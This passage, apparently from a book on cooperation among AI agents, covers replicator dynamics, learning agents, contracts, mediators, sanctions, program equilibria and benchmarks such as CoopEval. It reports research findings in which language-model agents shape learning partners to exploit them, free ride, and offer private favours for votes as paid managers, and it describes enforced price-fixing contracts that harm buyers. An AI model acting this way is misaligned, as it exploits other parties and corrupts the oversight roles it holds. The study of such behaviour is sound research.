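So far, players have chosen their strategies by comparing payoffs. Selection can lead to similar results without anyone making the comparison. It happens whenever strategies that earn more become more common, whether because their users have more offspring, because other people copy them, or because companies retire the agents that earn less. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the usual model in 1978. If a share x of the population uses a strategy, the replicator equation gives the rate at which the share changes as

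dx/dt = x × (f − f̄),

where f is the average payoff of that strategy and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. When there are only two strategies, the right side equals x(1 − x) times the difference between their payoffs.

Take a population that plays Bill and Rose's game once with each random partner. If a share x cooperates, a cooperator averages 2x and a defector averages 3x + (1 − x), or 1 + 2x. Defectors are always ahead by 1, so

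dx/dt = −x(1 − x).

The share of cooperators falls from any starting point below 100%. If it starts at 99%, the equation gives:

| Time | Cooperators | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1.99 |
| 5 | 40% | 1.40 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 1.00 |

The strategy that earns more always spreads, yet everyone ends up earning about half as much as at the start. *Human cooperation* (2013) describes the same process in biological terms. Selection removes cooperators until only defectors remain, unless the way individuals interact gives cooperators an advantage.

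Repetition with the same partner can provide that advantage. Let each pair now play repeatedly with δ = 0.8, and let a share x of the population play tit-for-tat while the rest always defect. The payoffs are the same as for grim trigger: 10 each for two tit-for-tat players, 5 each for two defectors, and 4 and 7 when a tit-for-tat player meets a defector. Tit-for-tat therefore averages 10x + 4(1 − x), or 4 + 6x, and constant defection averages 7x + 5(1 − x), or 5 + 2x. This gives

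dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 1).

Tit-for-tat dies out if it starts below 1/4 of the population and takes over if it starts above that. This threshold equals the confidence a player needed before choosing grim trigger, but here the outcome doesn't depend on players' confidence.

Axelrod pointed out that a few tit-for-tat players can still succeed among defectors if they tend to meet each other. If each plays a share r of their games with other tit-for-tat players, they average 10r + 4(1 − r), while the defectors around them get about 5. The tit-for-tat players therefore spread when r is above 1/6.

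Tit-for-tat is less secure after it has taken over than the equation suggests. Without defectors, players who always cooperate earn exactly as much as tit-for-tat players, so their share can grow by chance. A defector gets 15 from each unconditional cooperator but only 7 from each tit-for-tat player. If unconditional cooperators make up more than 3/8 of the population, a defector averages more than the 10 that the others earn, and defection can spread again. Nowak and Sigmund's simulations of indirect reciprocity kept cycling in a similar way. Discriminators displaced defectors, indiscriminate helpers gradually displaced discriminators, and defectors then returned.

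The replicator equation contains no term for the group's total payoff. Selection spreads whichever strategy the rules of the game reward. That was defection in the one-shot game, and reciprocity in the repeated game if enough players already practised it. The make-up and size of the population also affect selection, as they affected copying in Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game.

### Learners that treat their partners as fixed

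A program that learns by trial and error goes through something like selection on its own, because it tries different actions and repeats the ones that earned more. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that both selection and this kind of learning can follow replicator equations. They prove that mutual defection is the only best-response equilibrium for such learners in the one-shot dilemma, however often they experiment.

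Bill and Rose's learners can settle into cooperating more often than not if they start out optimistic about cooperation and take a random action less than about 29% of the time. Geng and colleagues attribute this to biased estimates. The learners don't try defection often enough to discover that it has a higher payoff, and the cooperation disappears when they experiment more. Prices can stay high among simple pricing programs for a similar reason.

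Defection also tends to earn more early in a repeated game. At first, both learners act more or less at random. Because a random partner doesn't respond to its moves, Bill's learner finds that defecting earns 1 more per round, and Rose's finds the same. Both learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate. Each treats the other as a fixed part of the environment, although the other is also learning.

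This drift is not inevitable. Geng and colleagues let learners remember the previous round and give a weight γ to the next round's payoff, which plays the same role as δ. Grim trigger can then be stable if γ is above c/b, which is 1/2 for Bill and Rose, but it breaks down when γ is large and experiments are rare. Pavlov withstands experiments better but is stable only if γ is above c/(b − c). This threshold is 1 with Bill and Rose's payoffs, so no learner that discounts the future can meet it. If cooperation were worth 3 to the partner, the threshold would be 1/2. Tit-for-tat is not stable for these learners at any γ, because a learner facing it does better by always cooperating or always defecting.

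Reputation can also support cooperation among learners if γq is above c/b. Under image scoring, the reward for helping comes later and only from partners who know about it, so it is discounted by both γ and q. At γ = 0.8, q must be above 0.625 rather than 0.5. But in this calculation the learners automatically refuse to help bad recipients and learn only how to treat good ones, so the problem of Bill and Dan does not arise.

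Learners can cooperate even without any information about their partners if defection damages something they will use again. In one of Geng and colleagues' models, contributions to a public good are multiplied by a larger factor when the environment is in good condition. Each defector raises the risk that the environment will decline, and it recovers only if everyone cooperates. By their formula, with factors of 3 in good conditions and 1 in bad, and γ = 0.8, cooperation is stable in groups of up to four. In a group of five, each member's share of the good and of the damage is too small to keep cooperation stable.

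### Opponent shaping

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method called LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness") to deal with the drift to defection. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy to do better against its partner's current strategy. A LOLA learner estimates how its partner's next learning step will change the partner's strategy, and accounts for its own influence on that step. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of ordinary learners ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA learners usually arrived at something close to tit-for-tat.

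The extortion example illustrates the difference. Let p be the chance, previously 0.8, that Bill cooperates after Rose has cooperated. If she cooperates in a share x of rounds, Bill averages 1 − px + 2x and she averages 1 + (2p − 1)x. A learner that treats x as fixed can always raise Bill's payoff by lowering p, so it eventually defects all the time. Rose learns to cooperate when p is above 1/2 and to defect when it is below, so a learner that anticipates her learning keeps p above 1/2.

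Bill has no reason to keep p far above 1/2, though. At p = 0.55, Rose learns to cooperate every time and gets 1.1, while Bill gets 2.45. Influencing how a partner learns, which researchers call opponent shaping, can therefore produce either cooperation or exploitation.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents can influence how their partners learn. Its method, ShapeLLM, is "model-free": the shaping agent learns from interaction instead of calculating its partner's next learning step. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken, shaping agents steered their partners towards results that favoured the shaper. In the repeated stag hunt and a modified prisoner's dilemma, the results were good for both. The authors believe this is the first study of opponent shaping with LLM agents, so it shows that shaping is possible but not how common it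 is. Shaping also requires a partner that is still learning. A developer could use it to train agents to reciprocate, but a rival could also use it to exploit an agent that keeps learning after deployment.

### Imitation among 9,216 strategies

Many AI agents will deal with large numbers of strangers and have no record of what each one did. Willis and colleagues studied this situation by having language models write strategies instead of choosing each move. Each model described a strategy in ordinary language, then turned it into a Python program. The researchers asked for either a "collective" or a "selfish" strategy, using four synonyms for each term. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each of three games, for a total of 9,216.

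Two of the games are the public goods game and the commons described earlier. The third is a version of the collective-risk game. In each round, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps 1. Each match lasted 20 rounds. The programs could see how many others had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones, so they could not retaliate against individuals or build reputations.

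This method lets developers read a strategy before anyone uses it. GPT-5.4 Mini's most typical selfish program for the public goods game defects in the first round and stops cooperating for good after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of the others cooperated. Copies of this program can therefore never start cooperating with one another. Groups made up mostly of GPT's selfish strategies came close to the lowest possible payoff.

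Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy each other's choice of model and prompt. In each generation, every user's agent played four matches in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared payoffs with one other user and was more likely to copy a higher earner. The selection pressure was moderate, as a user copied someone with the same payoff half the time and someone with the greatest possible advantage 73% of the time. The table gives averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations, over 100 runs. Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest.

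| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Commons | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish prompts dominated all three games in groups of 64, and welfare was low. In the collective-risk game it was 23%, below the roughly 24% that universal defection would score. Universal defection scores above zero because the lowest total comes from falling one contributor short, when many have contributed and nobody benefits.

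In the public goods game, a defector earns exactly 1 more per round than a cooperator in the same group, so comparisons within a group always favour defection. Cooperators can earn more overall only because groups with more cooperators earn more. This advantage almost vanishes in large groups, because their shares of cooperators are so similar. If half the users cooperate, the share typically differs from one half by about 25 percentage points in random groups of 4, but by only about 6 in groups of 64.

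The labels "collective" and "selfish" describe a strategy's prompt, which its behaviour may not match. In the commons with groups of four, Gemini's strategies made up 84% of the population, and about half of them were selfish, yet welfare was still 91%. In small groups, Gemini's selfish strategies took little enough to preserve the stock. When Willis and colleagues made users much more likely to copy higher earners, the share of collective prompts in this game fell to 12%, but welfare rose to 94%. The same change reduced welfare in the small-group public goods game from 65% to 49%.

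Large groups did poorly at every strength of copying that Willis and colleagues tested, and increasing the number of matches per generation made little difference, so the effect of group size is the most reliable finding. The games explain this effect at least as much as the models do, since any process that copies high earners would tend to favour free riders in large groups playing these games. The simulation also leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and communication between agents. Willis and colleagues present the results as an indication of risk and recommend adding reputation, communication or limits on what agents can do.

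### Programming the agents around you

Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, modelled how people would behave if AI agents took some of the places in a public goods game. They simulated 1,024 players over 10,000 generations. Each player had a probability of contributing, and players who earned more left more descendants. Each played in a group of five with four neighbours, some of whom were AI agents. The study compared three policies for the agents.

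The first policy required agents to always contribute. This increased total contributions but did not change players' behavior, because the advantage of free riding doesn't depend on how many others contribute. Players still contributed only when the multiplier was above about 5, the size of the group.

Under the second policy, each player controlled how often the agents around them contributed. Players evolved to make the agents contribute while defecting themselves. With a multiplier of 3, for example, each unit contributed returns 0.6 to the player, who gives up 1 to contribute it themselves but nothing when an agent does. Hintze and Adami compare this to a driver on a slip road who could program self-driving cars to let the driver merge, and who would lose nothing by making those cars wait.

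This result depends on who bears the loss when the agents contribute. In the model, the player loses nothing, and the agents have no principals of their own. Real agents usually do, and a principal would object if a stranger could set their agent to give way. The model is therefore compatible with the earlier argument that principals prefer partisan agents, because people want their own agents to be partisan and other people's to be considerate.

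The third policy made the agents copy the player. If agents take a share ρ of the other places in a group of n, a player who contributes brings in 1 + ρ(n − 1) units on average, counting their own. Each unit returns k/n, so contributing pays when

k ≥ n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)).

In a group of five with no agents, the multiplier must be at least 5. The minimum drops to 2.5 if agents take a quarter of the other places and to about 1.7 if they take half. The simulations matched this formula. The agents act like tit-for-tat players who respond immediately, which gives the other players a selfish reason to contribute. But Hintze and Adami assume the agents copy perfectly, and acknowledge that people and systems based on language models are more complicated than a single probability. Someone would also have to provide agents that contribute at their own expense whenever the player does.

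*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a more encouraging result from an experiment with human participants. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when participants delegated their decisions to an agent that played for them. The improvement was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. The participants chose how an agent would act on their behalf, whereas Hintze and Adami's players controlled agents whose contributions did not reduce the players' own payoffs.

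## Contracts, mediators and sanctions

Repetition and reputation support cooperation because someone can respond to a defection later. But Bill and Rose can cooperate even in a single meeting if they can agree beforehand to change the rules. Suppose they can sign a contract under which anyone who keeps their cap pays the other player 2, and the contract takes effect only if both sign. The payments change the game to this:

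| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | **2, 2** | 2, 1 |
| **Bill keeps** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 2 by giving. If he keeps instead, he gets 3 but has to pay her 2, which leaves him with 1. If Rose keeps, Bill gets 2 by giving, all of it from her payment. If he keeps too, the two payments cancel out and he gets 1. Giving is therefore dominant, and when both give, neither pays anything.

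A payment of t has this effect in any prisoner's dilemma if it is larger than both greed and fear. Against a cooperator, defecting is worth T − t, so cooperating is better when t is above T − R (greed). Against a defector, cooperating is worth S + t, which is more than P when t is above P − S (fear). For Bill and Rose, any payment above 1 is enough.

Requiring both signatures removes the risk of signing the contract. If Bill alone promised to pay 2 for keeping his cap, he would give it away, Rose would keep hers, and he would get 0. When both must sign, Bill gets 2 instead of 1 by signing if Rose signs too, and 1 either way if she doesn't.

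### Coase and the trouble with separate promises

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people whose actions affect one another will bargain to an efficient outcome, one that leaves no Pareto improvement, if their rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. Rose's gift is worth 2 to Bill and costs her 1, so both would benefit if he bought it at any price between 1 and 2.

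*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) studied games in which each player makes promises separately instead of signing a joint contract. Before the game, players can bind themselves to pay each other for particular actions. Everyone knows the payoffs, and making and enforcing promises costs nothing. In one example, two players each decide whether to contribute a unit of a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3.

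| | Contribute | Don't contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Don't contribute** | 4, −1 | **0, 0** |

Suppose the players' promises would lead both to contribute, for a total payoff of 4. One player can instead promise to return anything the other pays her, which cancels his offer, and to pay him slightly more than 1 if he contributes. Contributing alone now earns him slightly more than 0, so he does it. She contributes nothing and ends up with almost 3. He could have done the same to her, so each player can secure almost 3. A total of 4 can't give them both that much, so at least one of them would do better by changing their promise, and full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

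By this reasoning, a player can secure about T + S − P by paying the other to cooperate alone. That is more than R whenever greed is larger than fear. In Bill and Rose's game greed and fear are equal, so paying the other player earns exactly 2, the same as mutual cooperation. If each promises the other exactly 1 for giving, cooperation is still possible, but only if both give when indifferent. Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie as showing that unilateral promises can't achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but this depends on the payoffs.

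Jackson and Wilkie also found that some games with efficient equilibria lose all of them once players can make separate promises. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that players who take turns making offers can sustain more efficient outcomes, of a certain type, than players who make them simultaneously. Jackson and Wilkie expect institutions such as restrictions on contracts or third-party adjudication to emerge where separate promises fail. The contract between Bill and Rose avoids the problem because neither can change its terms alone.

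### A mediator who acts for the players

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz (2009) studied a remedy that involves no payments. Players can delegate their choice to a mediator that has announced how it will act. For example, the mediator could give away both caps if Bill and Rose both delegate, but keep the delegator's cap if only one of them does.

| | Rose gives | Rose keeps | Rose delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
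| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | **1, 1** | 1, 1 |
| **Bill delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | **2, 2** |

If Rose doesn't delegate, Bill does equally well by delegating or keeping his cap. If she does delegate, he gets 2 by delegating and 1 by keeping. Delegating is therefore never worse than keeping, sometimes better, and always better than giving. A traffic light could not do this, because it leaves each player free to defect.

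The mediator must keep a lone delegator's caps. If it gave them away, delegating would be the same as giving, and neither player would do it. In a larger group, the mediator must also refuse to contribute unless everyone delegates. In a public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5, each player gets 1.5 if all three delegate and the mediator contributes for them. If the mediator also contributed when only two delegated, the third could get 2 by staying out. But requiring everyone to delegate means that one confused agent can end cooperation for the whole group.

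### Comparing four mechanisms

Contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation are cooperation mechanisms. They change a game's rules or information so that cooperation becomes an equilibrium, without changing what the players want. Tewolde and colleagues compared them in CoopEval, a benchmark they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

The first theorem covers any game that has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers. With contracts or mediation, the players can get the payoffs of the preferred outcome in equilibrium. The same is true of repetition if δ is high enough, and of reputation if players can also trace the records of their partners' earlier partners. These equilibria are subgame perfect, which means each player's strategy remains a best response at every point in the game, even after someone has departed from the plan.

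The proof uses strategies similar to grim trigger. Everyone follows the plan for the preferred outcome, and if anyone departs from it, all return to the original equilibrium. With a mediator, a player departs by failing to delegate. With a contract, each player who follows the plan collects a large payment from each of the others, so the payments cancel out if everyone complies. If anyone refuses to sign, the players return to the original equilibrium.

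Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem does not rule it out. Bill gains nothing by signing a contract if Rose will refuse any contract and keep her cap. He also gains nothing by delegating if she never will, or by cooperating if she will defect in every round whatever he does. Each mechanism, like repetition, therefore replaces the problem of temptation with the problem of selecting an equilibrium.

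Trying to cooperate is less risky with a contract or mediator than with grim trigger, though. If Bill signs or delegates and Rose does not, he still gets 1, as he would have without the mechanism. If he plays grim trigger against a constant defector at δ = 0.8, he gets 4 instead of the 5 he would get by always defecting. Contracts and mediators thus require less assurance that the other player will cooperate, and one might expect them to work better among agents that don't know whom they are facing.

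### What the models did

CoopEval tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning (counted as two models). The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points. The main games were Bill and Rose's prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma with claims from 2 to 5, the three-player public goods game described above, and a trust game. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest another $4 with a partner, whose business quadruples all investments, and the partner decides whether to share the proceeds. Sharing costs the partner money whatever the investor does, so a selfish partner won't share, and a selfish investor who expects this won't invest.

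Every model played against every other model and copies of itself, with three runs of each combination and more than 50,000 decisions in total. The repetition and reputation settings used δ = 0.8 and showed agents the last three rounds. For contracts and mediation, each agent proposed a design, all agents voted, and the winning design became available. A contract took effect only if every agent signed it.

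The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from universal cooperation. "Partner's record" means that agents saw only their new partner's interactions, while "extended record" also included those of the partner's former partners, and so on.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
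|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, extended record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

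Contracts and mediation have the highest averages, but much of their lead comes from the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. Repetition does nearly as well as they do in the prisoner's dilemma and better than both in the trust game.

In a stag hunt, which the averages leave out, the mechanisms rank in almost the reverse order. Universal cooperation yields a payoff of 5. The agents averaged 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition, and 4.89 and 4.96 with the two kinds of reputation. This makes sense if the main obstacle is fear, because a record of past cooperation can reassure agents that others will cooperate, without anyone designing new incentives. GPT-4o and Qwen in particular did poorly with contracts in this game.

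Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts and mediation did well in the dilemmas because agents can easily see how they change the incentives. Reputation requires an agent to interpret a history, predict what it means and choose a response. The extended record should help agents tell punishment from free riding, but it lowered the score, perhaps because the additional information distracted them. Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Shortening the history or lowering δ tended to increase cooperation under reputation, although a lower δ should make a good reputation less valuable.

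The agents usually designed workable mechanisms. Their mediators made mutual delegation an equilibrium 80–89% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and less often in the other two games. Their contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. Since all the agents voted on the proposals, one good design was often enough. GPT-4o and Qwen, however, often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was dominant but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

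Contracts can also redistribute the gains from cooperation. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138 with contracts, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.557. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 with contracts, although every player gets 1 if nobody contributes. That figure varied widely between runs, but it shows that an agent can leave its principal worse off by signing a bad contract.

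### What selection and the ranking show

The last column of the table shows what happens when users switch to models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues began with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the model that occasionally cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection produced almost complete cooperation. They could not run this test for reputation, because its payoffs come from a changing mix of partners rather than fixed match-ups.

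The models do not learn in this simulation. Cooperation increases because models that do well under the mechanism replace those that do badly, such as GPT-4o, which scored only 0.243 with mediation. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a mechanism works when some agents are weak or badly configured and nobody replaces them. The scores for equal shares are better evidence for that case.

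Tewolde cautions that CoopEval compared specific implementations, not families of mechanisms. The success of contracts and mediation may depend on the voting procedure, which left the agents with a single proposal. Tewolde and colleagues note that offering all the proposals at once would have created a severe coordination problem. Reputation might have done better if the agents had shared a rule for judging past behaviour, such as one of the leading eight. The ranking is therefore only weak evidence about contracts and reputation in general, though it is good evidence about the designs tested.

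### Paying to punish

Groups can also deter free riders by penalizing them. In a public goods game with seven players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, each token contributed returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the contributor. A player who keeps all 20 therefore gains about 15.4 compared with contributing them all. Suppose the players can spend tokens to punish one another after they see the contributions, and each token spent takes 3 from its target. If the other six each spend one token, the free rider loses 18, which is more than the gain from free riding.

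But if this is the only round, a player gains nothing by spending tokens on punishment, because the contributions have already been made. Even if punishment would improve later contributions, each player would rather save a token and leave the punishing to others. This is called the second-order free-rider problem, because players can free-ride on each other's punishing as well as on each other's contributions. Punishing those who fail to punish has the same problem, since someone must spend tokens on that too. If selfish players foresee all this, they won't take the threat of punishment seriously and won't contribute.

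People often punish others even when they have to pay to do it. In experiments that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2000, contributions to a shared fund were much higher when participants could pay to reduce one another's payoffs, even when the groups changed every round. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach later let participants choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Many avoided sanctions at first, but in the final periods about 93% chose the group that had them.

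Punishment directly reduces the group's total payoff as well as the punisher's. In the example, each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target, so the group loses 4. Punishment benefits the group only if it raises contributions enough to make up for this loss, which is easiest when the threat alone keeps people contributing.

### Communities that govern a commons

Hardin's herdsmen have no way to make or enforce rules among themselves, so he concluded that avoiding ruin requires private property or outside coercion. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom replied with cases of communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. Their members typically knew who had the right to use the resource, helped make the rules, monitored one another and imposed small penalties that grew with repeated offences.

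Some of their rules also eased the second-order problem. In the Swiss village of Törbel, nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine, so the fines paid for enforcement. In some Spanish irrigation systems, farmers took water in turn, and the next farmer in line had a selfish reason to make sure the current one stopped on time.

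Ostrom selected many of these cases because they had lasted, though she also described communities that failed. Her evidence shows that users can govern a commons without privatising it or handing it to the state, but it doesn't show how often they will succeed. It also comes from places where people knew their neighbours and expected to go on living beside them, and many AI agents will meet in less favourable conditions.

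### Reasoning models that can punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language models a game based on the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Seven copies of one model played for 15 rounds, with the same endowment, multiplier and cost of punishment as in the example above. Each round, every agent chose a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how much to contribute to that group's fund. Members of the group with sanctions could also reward one another, at a cost of 1 token for each token the recipient gained. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so they could not track individuals. The prompts did not specify a goal.

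If every agent free rode, each would get 40 tokens per round, including 20 that it could have spent on sanctions. Full cooperation would give each agent 52. An agent counts as a free rider in a round if it contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose group with sanctions | Free riders | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
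| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

The reasoning models, in the last five rows, all contributed less on average than the other models. People in the original experiment contributed 18.3. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning can undermine cooperation, and Li and Shirado concluded the same from games without sanctions. But o3-mini's contributions rose with its level of reasoning, from 9.3 to 12.6. All five reasoning entries also come from OpenAI, so other aspects of their training might explain the difference. The models may also have pursued different goals, because none was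 stated.

Higher contributions do not always make a group better off. As o3-mini's contributions rose, its average payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0. At the highest level of reasoning, it earned less than it would have if everyone had free ridden, so sanctions destroyed more than the contributions created. GPT-4o contributed a moderate amount and earned the most. The models without reasoning relied mainly on rewards, while the human participants punished more than they rewarded. Rewards do not reduce the group's total payoff, because they only move tokens from one member to another.

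### Groups with a manager

If punishment is one member's job, nobody can assume that someone else will do it. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests this arrangement with groups of five agents over 20 rounds. The game again has 20 tokens per agent and a multiplier of 1.6. That member, the manager, sees individual contributions, while the workers see only the total. The manager can spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishment and 10 on rewards, and each token changes the target's payoff by 3.

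The manager pays for the tokens, so a purely selfish manager would still not punish anyone in a final round, but punishing in earlier rounds may be worthwhile. A worker gains 13.6 by contributing nothing, so a punishment of 5 tokens, which takes away 15, is enough to deter free riding. If the worker then contributes everything, the manager receives 6.4 more per round and recovers the cost after one round.

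Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok 3 cooperated 16% of the time on its own and 100% of the time under a manager. But the groups with a manager could also exchange messages, and messages alone raised Grok's rate to 95%. Qwen Plus cooperated 62% of the time with messages alone and between 56% and 76% with messages and a manager, depending on how the group chose the manager. These comparisons suggest that communication accounted for most of the difference. The measure of cooperation is also lenient, because it counts any contribution above zero.

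Mixed groups provide better evidence that a manager helps, since they could exchange messages both with and without one. Each group included five of the six models. With an elected manager, every group cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without a manager, the group that left out Qwen still cooperated 99.5% of the time, but the others dropped to between 80.5% and 90%. One Qwen agent among four Claude agents did not cause such a drop. A manager may therefore matter most when a group has more than one likely defector.

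Adding a manager created new problems. When the role came with a salary of 5 tokens per round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok offered private favours for votes, which they had not done without the salary. Single-model groups never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in only 4 of 48, partly because the challengers split the vote.

All these figures come from only a few runs per condition, without variance estimates, and identical conditions sometimes gave very different results. With no manager and no messages, Gemini's cooperation rate was 96% in one experiment and 55.5% in another. Small differences between conditions in this study are therefore uninformative, and even some large ones may be unreliable.

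### What each scheme presupposes

Contracts, mediators and sanctions require different conditions outside the game. Payoffs are transferable if one player can give some of theirs to another, as with money.

| Scheme | Enforcement | Identity | Transferable payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | someone verifies actions and collects payments | signatories cannot simply disappear | needed |
| Mediator | the mediator controls delegated actions and keeps to its plan | the mediator knows who has delegated | not needed |
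| Punishment by members or a manager | someone can impose losses that the target cannot avoid | each contribution is traceable to a member | not needed |
| Repetition | the players themselves | each player recognises the partner | not needed |
| Reputation | later partners | names last and records are reliable | not needed |

Software can make some of these requirements easier to meet. A platform could hold a deposit of 2 from each of Bill's and Rose's agents, and if one defected, pay its deposit to the other side. This would secure the payment even if an agent vanished or changed its name. But the platform would still have to know who had defected. It can easily count the requests that an agent sends to a server, but it may not be able to tell whether an agent made an honest effort on a shared task.

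Payments do not help if the players value things that money can't replace. The two relief agencies from the earlier example might not accept cash as compensation for a truck that arrives too late. A mediator could still coordinate their trucks, but both agencies would have to trust it with the decision and know that its operator could not change the published plan after they had delegated.

Enforcement can also sustain cooperation that harms others. Suppose the two sellers from the earlier pricing example, who earn 8 each at the high price, sign a contract under which a seller who undercuts the other pays 9. Undercutting then earns less than 7, so charging the high price becomes the dominant strategy even in a single round, and the buyers lose 24. A platform that enforced every contract its agents signed would also enforce this one.

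## Cooperation through readable code or similarity

Contracts and mediators need an outsider to enforce them. Bill and Rose could cooperate without one if Bill could bind himself to a conditional choice, such as giving away his cap only if Rose gives away hers. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces this idea to Schelling in 1956 and Nigel Howard in 1971. In Howard's version, only one player can make such a commitment, and the other just acts. If both make one, their commitments are circular. Each gives if the other gives, which is consistent with both giving and with both keeping.

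Software has two ways to achieve cooperation that people mostly lack. A program can base its choice on the other player's program instead of the other player's action. Two copies of a program may also be able to count on making the same choice, even if neither reads any code.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other's source code and returns "cooperate" or "defect". If a program never stops running, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) assigns it a default action, such as defection. A program equilibrium, as Moshe Tennenholtz defined it in 2004, is a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

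Tennenholtz showed that players can cooperate in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma by submitting a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), descriptions of this program go back to 1984. If Bill and Rose both submit it, they get 2 each. If Rose submits anything else, Bill's program defects and she gets at most 1. Submitting this program therefore has the same payoffs as delegating to the mediator, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as it was with the mediator.

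Exact matching is fragile. An extra blank line or a renamed variable makes two programs different, so they defect even though they follow the same rule. The players therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

### Proof and simulation

Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed a more flexible program, usually called FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It can also cooperate with programs whose code is quite different from its own.

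The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, since each cooperates only after proving that the other will. Let C be the statement that both cooperate.

1. If C has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so C is true. The proof system can establish this from the code, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains.
2. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 states that if a system can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true", it can also prove C.
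3. C therefore has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if C has a proof, then C", it can prove C. The argument uses a sentence L that is constructed to be equivalent to "if L has a proof, then C". Suppose L has a proof. The system can then prove "if L has a proof, then C", and it can also verify that L has a proof, so it can prove C. By the theorem's premise, C is then true. This establishes that if L has a proof, then C, which is equivalent to L. The system has now proved L, and C follows.

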